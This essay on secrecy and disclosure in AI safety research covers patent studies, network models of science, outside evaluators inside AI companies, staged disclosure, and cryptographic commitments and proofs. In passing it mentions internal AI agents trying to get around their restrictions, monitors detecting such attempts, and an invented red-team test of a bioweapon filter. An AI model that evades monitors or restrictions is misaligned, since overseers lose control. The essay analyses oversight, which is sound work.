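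In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) tracked citations to more than 2,000 papers, each the first to describe a type of mouse. About a tenth of the papers were on mice covered by the agreements, and they compared changes in citations to these with changes for mice that DuPont's patents didn't cover. Citations to papers on the newly opened mice rose significantly. Williams reports that an earlier version of the study found an increase of 20% to 40%, which is close to her own estimate for genes.

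Most of the new citations came from researchers or institutions that had never cited that mouse before. The citing papers also appeared in a wider range of journals and used keywords not previously linked to the mouse. Academics had found it hard to get Cre-lox mice at all, and opening access to them led mainly to more basic research. Academics could already get Onco mice but needed separate licences as their work became more practical, and opening access to these mice led mainly to more applied research.

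The published version of the paper, by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2016), found that scientists did not invent fewer mice when they couldn't control how others used them, although DuPont could have argued that they would.

### When sharing less might help

There is also a respectable argument that scientists can share too much. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulated groups of scientists who learn from their own experiments and their colleagues'. In some circumstances, the group was more likely to reach the truth when its members knew less about each other's results.

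A small example shows how this can happen. Three doctors, Ana, Ben and Chloe, know that an old treatment cures 50% of patients. A new one cures either 60% or 40%, and they don't know which. (In fact it is 60%.) Each doctor uses whichever treatment she or he thinks is better, so a doctor who loses faith in the new one stops collecting evidence about it. Every cure multiplies the odds that the new treatment is the better one by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every failure divides them by 1.5. After $s$ cures and $f$ failures,

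$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times 1.5^{\,s-f}.$$

Ana and Ben start 55% confident in the new treatment, and Chloe starts 65% confident. Each tries it on ten patients. Ana is unlucky and cures only three, while Ben cures five and Chloe six. If they share their results, they see 14 cures and 16 failures. Ana's and Ben's confidence drops to 35% and Chloe's to 45%, so all three return to the old treatment and never find out that the new one is better.

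Now suppose Ana and Chloe each talk only to Ben. Chloe doesn't hear about Ana's bad luck, so she sees 11 cures out of 20, becomes 81% confident and carries on, though the other two stop. If she cures six of her next ten patients, Ben is back at 55% and tries again. If Ben then cures six out of ten in each of two rounds, Ana is back at 55% as well.

In a larger simulation, ten researchers compared a treatment that cures 50% of patients with a new one that cures 50.1%. They settled on the better treatment 89% of the time when everyone shared with everyone, and 97% of the time when each shared with only two neighbours. But researchers who share less take longer to settle. With average luck, our three doctors would have cured 18 of their first 30 patients, and if they had shared everything, they would all have been over 90% confident after one round.

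Angere and Olsson (2016) cite studies in social psychology, economics and other fields that also found dense communication harmful to groups in a wide range of cases.

But Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2015) showed that results like Zollman's do not hold up well when the model's parameters change. They argue that only robust results should guide advice to real scientists, and that telling scientists to communicate less is generally bad advice.

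The doctors' example helps to explain why. If all three share everything, the chance that they all give up after the first round is about 10%. That chance would fall to about 0.6% if the new treatment cured 70% of patients (and the doctors thought the only other possibility was 30%), or to about 0.02% if it cured 60% but each doctor had treated 100 patients instead of ten. When full sharing almost never misleads the group, sharing less can hardly improve its accuracy but still slows it down. In a later survey of such models, Zollman (2025) says there is no simple relationship between how a community is connected and what it comes to believe.

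Some choices in AI safety may well fall within the narrow range where sharing less helps. Researchers choosing between two unproven approaches often have so little data that they can barely tell which is better, so a group that ignores the prevailing opinion for a few years has some value.

Zollman's model is still a poor defence of nondisclosure, because Ana and Ben would have used the worse treatment forever if Chloe had not told Ben her results. MIRI did pursue an unfashionable alternative to gradient descent, but when the work failed, MIRI published no details that others could learn from.

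The mouse study found that openness led to more variety, which is compatible with Zollman because DuPont had been restricting a tool, and scientists who get a new tool can use it for different lines of research. Zollman's scientists all have the same tools, and hearing the same discouraging results leads them to make the same choice. A safety group could therefore share its code and test data immediately while letting separate teams work for a while without hearing each other's conclusions.

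### Fewer followers as a goal

None of the three economic studies concerns AI, and all of them count later work as a benefit, but AI safety researchers sometimes want less of it. The wartime patent office wanted to stop Germany and Japan from building on American radar, and a company that finds a way past its own model's safeguards hopes nobody will improve on it. Secrecy about such results is meant to reduce follow-on work. However, a drop of 20% to 30% would give little protection if someone doing the remaining work wanted a weapon. A company with a real hazard would need much stricter secrecy than Celera's, and would presumably lose more useful work.

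A licence that costs money or effort may also keep out the wrong people. Drug companies could afford Celera's data, and most of the extra research on DuPont's mice came from newcomers. A rich competitor would probably obtain or rediscover a restricted AI method, while a graduate student with a good criticism of it might give up.

For most safety methods, such as a better test for whether a model is lying, followers are the whole point, and they also find the mistakes. Suppose ten projects would build on an open result, and each has a 10% chance of exposing a serious error in it. Together they have a

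$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

chance of catching the error. If a restriction like Celera's removed two or three of the projects, the chance would fall to between 52% and 57%. If the group published nothing, there would be no outside projects, and the error would survive unless someone inside found it.

Delay probably does more harm in AI than it did in the 1940s. Wartime inventors eventually resumed work on ideas that had been secret for a few years, because a better radio circuit was still useful in 1946. By the time someone finds a flaw in a three-year-old safety test, a company may have already used the test to approve several models and then stopped using it.

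## Who may review secret work, and what they may publish

A company that doesn't want to publish a safety test can still let competent outsiders check it for flaws in private. Soviet physicists once settled a dispute in a similar way, by inviting a rival laboratory to check their results with its own measurements.

To get energy from nuclear fusion, physicists have to make a gas so hot that electrons come off its atoms, and then keep it away from the walls of the machine. In August 1968, Lev Artsimovich told a conference in Novosibirsk that T-3, a *tokamak* (a ring-shaped magnetic machine) in Moscow, had reached about 10 million degrees. This was far better than Western machines had managed, and many Western physicists didn't believe it. Artsimovich's team had measured the temperature indirectly, and a small number of unusually fast electrons could have inflated the figure. The British and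 Americans had no tokamak of their own to check the result with.

Britain's fusion laboratory at Culham had a more direct method, and Artsimovich invited its physicists to use it on T-3. In 1969, Nicol Peacock and his colleagues took their own laser equipment to Moscow, fired the laser through the hot gas and measured the light that the electrons scattered. Moving electrons change the wavelength of the light, so hotter ones spread the wavelengths out more. For light scattered at a right angle, the spread is roughly

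$$\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\lambda} \approx \sqrt{\frac{4kT}{mc^2}},$$

where $kT$ is the electrons' thermal energy and $mc^2$ is their rest energy. At 10 million degrees, the laser's red light, with a wavelength of 694 nanometres, spreads by about 57 nanometres to either side. At 1 million degrees it would spread by only 18. A few fast electrons would have added a faint fringe without widening the rest.

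The visitors found that Artsimovich had been right. They published their measurements in *Nature* that November, with a Soviet colleague as co-author, and in 1970 Princeton turned its main fusion machine into a tokamak.

Other physicists had good reasons to believe the visitors. The visitors had brought their own instruments, so a fault in the Soviet ones couldn't fool them. They knew the laser method very well, came from a rival laboratory and were free to publish what they found. Artsimovich had little to lose by letting them in, because both countries had opened their fusion research in the 1950s. An AI company has more to lose, since a visitor who learns how dangerous its models are may also learn how it makes them. When METR worked inside Anthropic in 2026, it had the expertise, but it relied on Anthropic's measurements, and Anthropic could cut parts of its report.

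### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, much like an employee's, and Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. The companies still decide whom to invite, which worries some experts, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should have expertise in testing frontier models and shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. METR does well on financial independence. It is funded mainly by donations and can't accept any from employees of frontier AI companies, though it gets a lot of free use of the companies' models. METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money.

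Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. A firm that Anthropic pays directly can lose a client by writing a harsh report. A pool that several companies had to pay into would pay the firm even if its report was harsh, as long as the companies didn't also choose which firms the pool hired.

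Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. However, a developer can still look for a lenient auditor.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose ways to make that harder. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company and work under standard terms, so that companies couldn't shop around for friendlier terms. Anyone moving between auditing and the industry, in either direction, would have to wait first. A separate body, modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms, would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Several of the authors work for organisations that review AI companies, including METR, so they would benefit from more auditing, though these rules would also restrict them.

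Evaluators' social ties to AI companies are harder to regulate than financial ones. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics attack some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many members are very worried about AI.

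These complaints are about opposite biases. A reviewer with friends at the company may go easy on it, while one who already fears AI may be too quick to see danger. The same reviewer could have both biases, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Reviewers from a different social circle would help, and Accenture can probably supply some, but Anthropic is paying those reviewers.

### What the reviewer gets to see

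Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on equipment Anthropic supplied, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

Charnock and his co-authors recommend access of this kind. They add that evaluators should get anything else they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, and that the company should tell them the reason. This is useful because an evaluator who doesn't know the reason can report that she didn't see something, but can't judge whether the refusal makes sense.

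Working on site doesn't guarantee much by itself. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, but they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said after Anthropic's announcement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The British physicists in Moscow had both expertise and a test of their own that they could repeat on the machine.

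A company that picks the date of an inspection can tidy up first. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits as an option but would prefer evaluators to be there all the time. They also want a serious incident to prompt a separate investigation.

The companies mainly fear leaks. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion include having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

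This fear is reasonable, because an evaluator who works at Anthropic in the autumn and OpenAI in the winter can't forget what she learned at Anthropic. But an engineer is less likely to mention a warning that his managers ignored if another employee is present. Charnock and his co-authors accept that companies may need to supervise evaluators to some extent, but they also suggest measures that would interfere less with interviews, such as limiting what evaluators can take out of the building, keeping them away from unrelated work and making them wait before they join a competitor.

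### Who may cut the report

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence." But on 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the two sources, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over entire reports. It usually removes confidential details and lets reviewers tell readers about any large redactions. Anthropic said the account didn't apply to all its work, because evaluators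 it had worked with before choose what to publish. But it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work.

So Anthropic partly confirmed the story. Its reason would justify reading a new firm's draft and pointing out mistakes, but Anthropic can do that without the power to approve the report. The public also needs an independent report more from a new firm than from METR, because it has no earlier reports to judge the new firm by.

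METR published its own approach on 14 October, and Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Anthropic can't veto a METR report, as Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, privileged legal material and information about the design of its models. Сизов also reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic cut.

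METR's report on Anthropic's research speed came out three weeks later, under the looser terms that let Anthropic remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The work began in August, before the announcement, so later reports may show more. That depends on how narrow the categories turn out to be, because much of what METR would want to say about faster research could count as information about how Anthropic designs its models.

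Letting reviewers mention that a company cut material from their report can help readers a lot. Suppose reviewers write 100 reports and find a serious problem in 20 cases. The companies cut the problem out of 15 of these reports. They also make important cuts to 20 of the other 80, for honest reasons. If the reviewers have to keep quiet about the cuts, readers see 95 reports that show no serious problem, but 15 of them (16%) had one removed. If the reviewers may say when a cut affects their conclusions, readers can trust the 60 of those reports that have no such note. They can be wary of the other 35, of which 43% had a problem removed. If reviewers may also say whether each cut was justified, as METR now may, readers can tell for many of those 35 whether the cut was made for honest reasons.

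Charnock and his co-authors consider four options for what the public gets from a review: nothing, a statement that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The evaluator would control the text, and the company would have only a narrow right to redact it. The evaluator would also say whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. The company would publish a reply saying which recommendations it planned to follow. Serious concerns that the company didn't resolve would go to its board or a similar body, and eventually to the government.

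### How much the auditor took on trust

Even an uncut report is limited by what the reviewer could check, so Brundage and colleagues propose giving each audit one of four *AI Assurance Levels*. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole company, including its internal models, its security and how it makes decisions about safety. At level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

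In January 2026, the authors considered level 1 the best anyone had achieved, and thought the leading companies should aim for level 2 soon. Nobody yet knew how to audit at level 3 or 4. METR's work at Anthropic that autumn looks closer to level 2, since it drew on interviews and internal data about the company's research as a whole, but METR still had to accept many of Anthropic's figures. If such a report stated its level at the top, readers would know that a determined company could have fooled the auditor.

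The paper also recommends that audits lapse automatically when one of their main assumptions stops being true. Such a rule would have been useful in May 2026, when METR published its review of Anthropic's February report, because Anthropic already had a more capable model than any the report covered.

But the levels measure how confident the auditor can be, and even a level 4 audit could be published as a single sentence. Brundage and his co-authors propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders might get a summary or a redacted version. They argue that openness alone can't produce well-founded trust, because many details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

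### Publishing evidence instead of verdicts

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that most of the companies' claims are too vague for anyone to verify, and that evaluators should produce and publish evidence about the risks themselves.

Checking a claim is less useful to readers when the claim is vague. An auditor can check whether a company's revenue was $3 billion because accountants have agreed on what counts as revenue. Nobody has agreed on what counts as a "low" risk of catastrophe, so an evaluator who confirms that rating tells readers mainly that she and the company use the word in the same way. Vague claims are also easy to keep true. An evaluator could have confirmed Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" without telling readers how close the figure was.

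*Evidence transparency* means publishing the evidence behind a conclusion so that readers can judge it for themselves. For example, an evaluator might count how often a company's internal agents try to get around their restrictions and how often the monitoring system detects these attempts. She would publish the counts, the test conditions and some examples. Readers who disagree about what "low" means could then apply their own standards. She could also do this at a company that has made no claims, where an auditor of claims would have nothing to check.

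As Brundage and his co-authors would point out, most readers couldn't interpret such evidence. But a few could, and the rest could read their interpretations. For example, the forum user dprkay posted an interpretation of the data points that METR published on Anthropic's progress.

Commercial secrecy is a harder problem for Cotra's proposal. One of Reuters' sources said that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. An evaluator who produces her own evidence avoids some of this, because a rival can't learn much about training a better model from a record of a model's misbehaviour. But the problem remains when she is judging how fast the company's training methods are improving. Readers may have to accept a verdict on that without seeing the evidence, or persuade a legislature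 to require more disclosure.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has proposed a more radical approach called "total research transparency." Companies would open up their research as a whole, instead of publishing evidence only on the questions that evaluators choose.

If companies did this, the public would no longer have to rely on a reviewer's word. Outsiders could find a flaw in a safety test before the company had used the test on several models. They could see disappointing experiments as well as successful ones, and work out for themselves how fast the research was going.

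But every rival would get each company's methods too, including rivals with weaker safeguards. A company that opened its research alone would give up its lead and get nothing in return, so governments would probably have to impose the rule on all companies at once. The leading company would have the most reason to fight it. The effect on the speed of AI progress is hard to predict. Followers would catch up sooner, but the leader would have less reason to spend billions of dollars on discoveries it had to give away.

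Some research, such as a working method for getting past a bioweapon filter, would also have to stay secret under almost any version of this rule. A reviewer the public trusts would have to decide which results were that dangerous and check that companies weren't using the exception to hide embarrassing ones. Even this proposal would therefore still need reviewers.

### What can go wrong with reviewers

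METR needs a company's permission to work inside it, and this affects its decisions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, describes several compromises. METR challenged redactions only when it had fairly strong objections, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also offered a "silent exit option," presumably a way for a company to drop out without public notice. METR stands by its conclusions, but says future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

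The silent exit is the most worrying of these, because it could affect which companies readers hear about. If six companies had started and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen a report on four companies, as they did. This may never have happened, but readers couldn't tell if it had.

Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. An evaluator with a legal right of access would be in a stronger position, because the company couldn't withdraw that access after an unfavorable report. Until such a right exists, a promise to disclose when a company ends an assessment early would at least discourage companies from doing so.

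There are also too few qualified people. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a complaint that METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. METR's website lists 27 technical staff besides its leaders. Putting six evaluators in each of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades would take 54 people. If evaluators couldn't work at two companies at once, the shortage would be worse, and they would lose the chance to notice that one company had solved a problem that another was still struggling with. Money alone won't fix the shortage quickly, because many of the people who understand these systems well enough to inspect them already work for the companies that build them.

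A reviewer who knows several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. The risk is lower when reviewers work on a company's premises, because the most sensitive material can stay there.

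METR also limits what its own staff know. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but colleagues outside the project can't point out mistakes in the work. MIRI's researchers had a similar problem when they weren't allowed to ask each other about their projects.

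A review may also reassure the public more than it should. Six people can examine only part of a large company, and METR can't order Anthropic to change anything. But people who hear that independent experts work inside Anthropic may assume that the experts would find any serious danger and could do something about it. A bare statement that a review took place, the second of the four options that Charnock and his co-authors consider, could be worse than no statement, because many readers would take it to mean that the company had passed.

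Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, and even they can't always prevent a bank from failing. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. The rules kept those warnings confidential, so depositors knew the bank was supervised but not what the supervisors had found.

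## Publishing later, publishing in part, and proving without showing

Readers would depend less on reviewers if secret results were eventually published. In 1940, American physicists set up a scheme to withhold papers on nuclear fission until it was safe to print them.

Physicists had tried a similar plan the year before. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would use fission research to build a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes the plan that Szilard and his friends cabled to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

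Leading British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, needed publications to raise money for work on nuclear power, and expected copies to reach Germany anyway. After that, anyone who held back a paper risked losing the credit for it, so most people went on publishing for another year.

### The fission committee

In April 1940, Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American scientific journals printed. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the government's official account of the bomb project, describes a voluntary system with which nearly everyone cooperated. Editors sent Breit the fission papers they were unsure about printing. He usually circulated them to the other five members of his subcommittee, then told the editors whether to print them.

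The journals recorded when they received each paper, so authors could still prove priority. In January and March 1941, Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted two letters on the discovery of plutonium to the *Physical Review*, which printed them in April 1946. Seaborg and one of his co-authors won a Nobel Prize for this work in 1951, so they seem to have lost little credit through the delay.

Authors could not always judge the danger of their own ideas, which is a good reason to ask someone else. In May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton asked Szilard whether to withhold a letter about getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium. Turner thought it was probably too speculative to do any harm, but Weart traces the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki to this idea.

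The scheme had no end date. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) draws on correspondence from the spring of 1946, when the journal's editor, John Tate, wanted to print 18 withheld letters and articles. He asked the president of the American Physical Society, who agreed that further delay "would do actual harm" but told him to ask an expert on declassification. The expert thought most of the material was probably safe and suggested asking another official. The government had published its own report describing plutonium eight months earlier.

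The most important withheld result may have been about graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia University found that graphite would work, and they kept the result secret. Early the next year, Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured graphite that he thought was pure and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons to be suitable. Impurities had probably spoiled his sample. The Germans then relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies later attacked.

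If Bothe had read Fermi's figure, he would probably have looked for a mistake in his own. Secrecy usually harms a field by preventing this kind of correction, but here it harmed the enemy, as the physicists had intended.

Historians disagree about how much the error mattered. Mark Walker has argued that German army officials heard from another physicist that impurities might explain Bothe's result, and chose heavy water because purifying graphite looked too expensive. In 1942 the army concluded that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war, so better graphite might have given Germany a working reactor but no bomb.

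The silence was also evidence of secret work. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

### What six months costs

People who find flaws in software also delay publication, but they set the end date at the start. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the software, then publishes it after a set time even if the company hasn't fixed it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has traditionally allowed 45 days. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days, and waits another 30 if the company fixes the flaw in that time, so that users can install the fix. In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw.

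Tate had to find somebody willing to approve publication, whereas a software company that wants more time has to persuade the researcher to wait. This makes it much harder for the company to hide an embarrassing flaw.

Disclosure deadlines work for software because most flaws can be fixed. The human body can't be patched like software, so instructions for making a dangerous virus are about as harmful after 90 days as before. A weakness in an AI company's filters is more like a software flaw, since the company can repair the filters or withdraw the model.

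The cost of delay depends on how long a result stays useful. Suppose a team waits $d$ months before publishing a safety test, critics then need $c$ months to find a mistake in it, and companies use the test for $L$ months in all. The share of its useful life during which people rely on the uncorrected version is

$$\frac{d + c}{L}.$$

If critics need three months to correct a test that stays useful for a year, the test goes uncorrected for 25% of its useful life with immediate publication and 75% with a six-month delay. If the test lasts only nine months, the same delay means the correction arrives just as everyone stops using it. Such a short life is plausible, because by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's own tests of research ability. By the same formula, a five-year delay affects only about a tenth of the life of a nuclear chemistry result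 that stays useful for fifty years.

Rapid change also means that some secrets don't need to be kept as long. An attack on one model's filters is less useful to misusers once the company has replaced both the model and the filters, which may happen in well under six months. It would therefore make sense to publish such an attack as soon as it stops working, or by a set deadline if the company hasn't fixed the flaw by then.

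### Releasing some of it now

If only one page of a paper is dangerous, a group can withhold that page and publish the rest. Navaie (2026) proposes a four-level "disclosure ladder" in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, and a group could apply it separately to each part of a result.

In an invented example, a company builds a filter to stop its model from helping with biological weapons. Forty testers make 2,000 attempts to get past it, and 20 succeed.

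| Level | What others get | What the company might release this way |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data, test procedure and overall results, as far as the law allows | How skilled the testers were, how long they had, what counted as a success, and the figure of 20 in 2,000 |
| L1: public with redactions | The same kind of material without the dangerous details, and a logged reason for the cuts | The full test report, without the wording of the attacks |
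| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders who agree to conditions | The 20 successful attacks and the filter, so that a second team can repeat the test |
| L3: delayed release | An announcement now that the material exists and why it is secret, and the material itself later | The wording of the attacks, once they no longer work |

Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial plans and data on side effects. An outsider who saw only the public material in the example could ask useful questions, such as whether any of the testers knew much biology.

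The evidence a company should provide also depends on what it claims, and Navaie sorts claims into four tiers. If the company says only that this type of filter looks promising (T0), it should label that as conjecture, list its main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. If it reports that the filter beat an older one, and other researchers may plan their work around this (T1), it should have fixed its analysis in advance, and it should report the failures and supply what others need to repeat the test. A claim that the filter reduces the risk of a catastrophe (T2) requires that an outside team has tried to repeat or break the result. If the company uses the result to justify releasing a model (T3), all eight of Navaie's principles apply unless a documented hazard prevents it.

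A committee would have to approve each restriction. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and normally an outside expert in the subject. On a signed form, they would record who could misuse the material, how likely and harmful that would be, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, and a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction. The public would see the members' names, the kinds of material withheld and that date. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, and at least half of its members would be new.

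This would have helped MIRI's donors, who didn't know what kinds of results MIRI was withholding or when it would reconsider. But Navaie doesn't say who appoints the committee, and a company that appointed the committee itself could choose people likely to agree with it.

Companies could also understate their claims. Navaie wants a lottery to choose which claims an outside team must check, partly so that a company can't avoid checks by calling an important claim a minor one. But the lottery would draw only from T2 and T3 claims, so a company could still avoid it by calling its claim T1.

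The field falls far short of these standards. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Ten papers is a small sample, and Navaie was the only person who assessed them. A company that adopted the scheme alone would take on burdens that its rivals avoided. Navaie suggests that journals, funders or regulators could impose it on everyone, as medical editors did with trial registration in 2004.

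### Committing to a hidden document

People who distrust hidden evidence often worry that its owner will change it later. A *cryptographic commitment* can prevent this. The owner runs the hidden document through a hash function, such as the NSA's SHA, and publishes the resulting string. If the document is later changed, it will no longer match the string.

Suppose a company wants to show that it decided what score would count as dangerous before it ran a test. (OpenAI never said what result would have put o3 over its threshold for biology.)

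1. The company writes a document $m$, which reads "We will call the model dangerous if it scores above 60%."
2. It attaches a long random string $r$.
3. It calculates the fingerprint $h = H(r, m)$ with a modern hash function $H$, and publishes $h$ somewhere that records the date.
4. It runs the test.
5. It publishes $r$ and $m$, and anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with $h$.

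Without the random string, a reader could work out the score by calculating the fingerprint of the same sentence with every score from 0 to 100 and seeing which one matched. The company can't change 60% to 80% after seeing the result, because it would need a second document with the same fingerprint. With a good 256-bit hash function, finding two matching documents takes about $2^{128}$ attempts.

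Scientists used to do this with anagrams, which are much less secure. In 1610 Galileo announced a discovery about Saturn in scrambled letters, and Johannes Kepler rearranged them into a message about the moons of Mars.

Commitments can mislead because nobody has to open all the ones they make. Someone who wants a reputation for predicting AI progress could take ten yes-or-no questions about the coming year and commit separately to all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of answers. A year later, they could open the correct set and never mention the others. A company could likewise commit to thresholds of 60%, 70% and 80%, then open whichever one its model stayed below.

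Readers can close this loophole only if they know how many commitments someone has made and count the unopened ones as failures. A public register could number the commitments and set a date for opening each, much as trial registries let doctors notice missing results. Counting the strings isn't enough, because a single string can commit someone to a list of 1,024 documents, and a standard method can reveal one entry while hiding the rest. The register's rules would have to require people to disclose the whole list.

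A company could also run the test privately, then commit to a threshold it knows its model will pass. To prevent this, an outsider could write the questions and hand them over only after the company has published the string.

Commitments are also useful for documents that may stay secret for years. Navaie wants researchers to publish fingerprints of their important files, so that an auditor can tell whether anyone has altered the files. METR could do the same for its unredacted report on Anthropic. If Parliament or a court later got a copy, it could confirm that nobody had edited the report.

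### Proving which model answered

A *zero-knowledge proof* can keep the evidence secret permanently, unlike a commitment, which is useful only if someone eventually opens it.

A small example uses the same arithmetic as the key exchange that Malcolm Williamson found at GCHQ. Alice has published $y = x^a$, calculated with a large modulus, and wants to convince Bob that she knows $a$ without revealing it.

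1. Alice picks a new random number $k$ and sends Bob $t = x^k$.
2. Bob tosses a coin.
3. If it is heads, Alice sends $k$, and Bob checks that $x^k = t$. If it is tails, she sends $s = k + a$, and Bob checks that $x^s = t \times y$.

An impostor who doesn't know $a$ can prepare an answer for heads or for tails, but not both, because subtracting one from the other would give her $a$. She therefore passes each round half the time, and all 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. Bob learns nothing about $a$, since each answer he sees looks like a random number.

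Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that proves a far more complicated statement. Someone who sends a question to an AI company can't tell whether the advertised model or a cheaper one answered it. With FlashProve, the company first publishes a commitment to its model's weights. It can then prove, without revealing the weights, that they produced a particular reply.

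Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports the time and storage required in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One high-end chip then proves about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

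This is still 72 to 94 times the chip time the model needs to answer normally, so no company would prove every reply. But a company could prove a few replies that its customers chose at random afterwards. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add 7% to 9% to the chip time needed to run the model. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies, it would have only a 5% chance of passing 300 such checks.

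FlashProve doesn't yet support spot checks like these very well. Its proofs cover a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because rounding in ordinary AI calculations varies slightly from run to run. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that the simplified version's top choice of token differs from the ordinary model's about 7% of the time on one set of texts and 9% on another. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that an honest company may therefore be unable to prove a genuine reply. A failed check would then not show that the company had cheated, unless it had agreed to serve customers the simplified version.

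By default, each proof also covers only the single token most likely to follow a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that models usually make between likely words. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress." It proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, but it doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the program people run all match.

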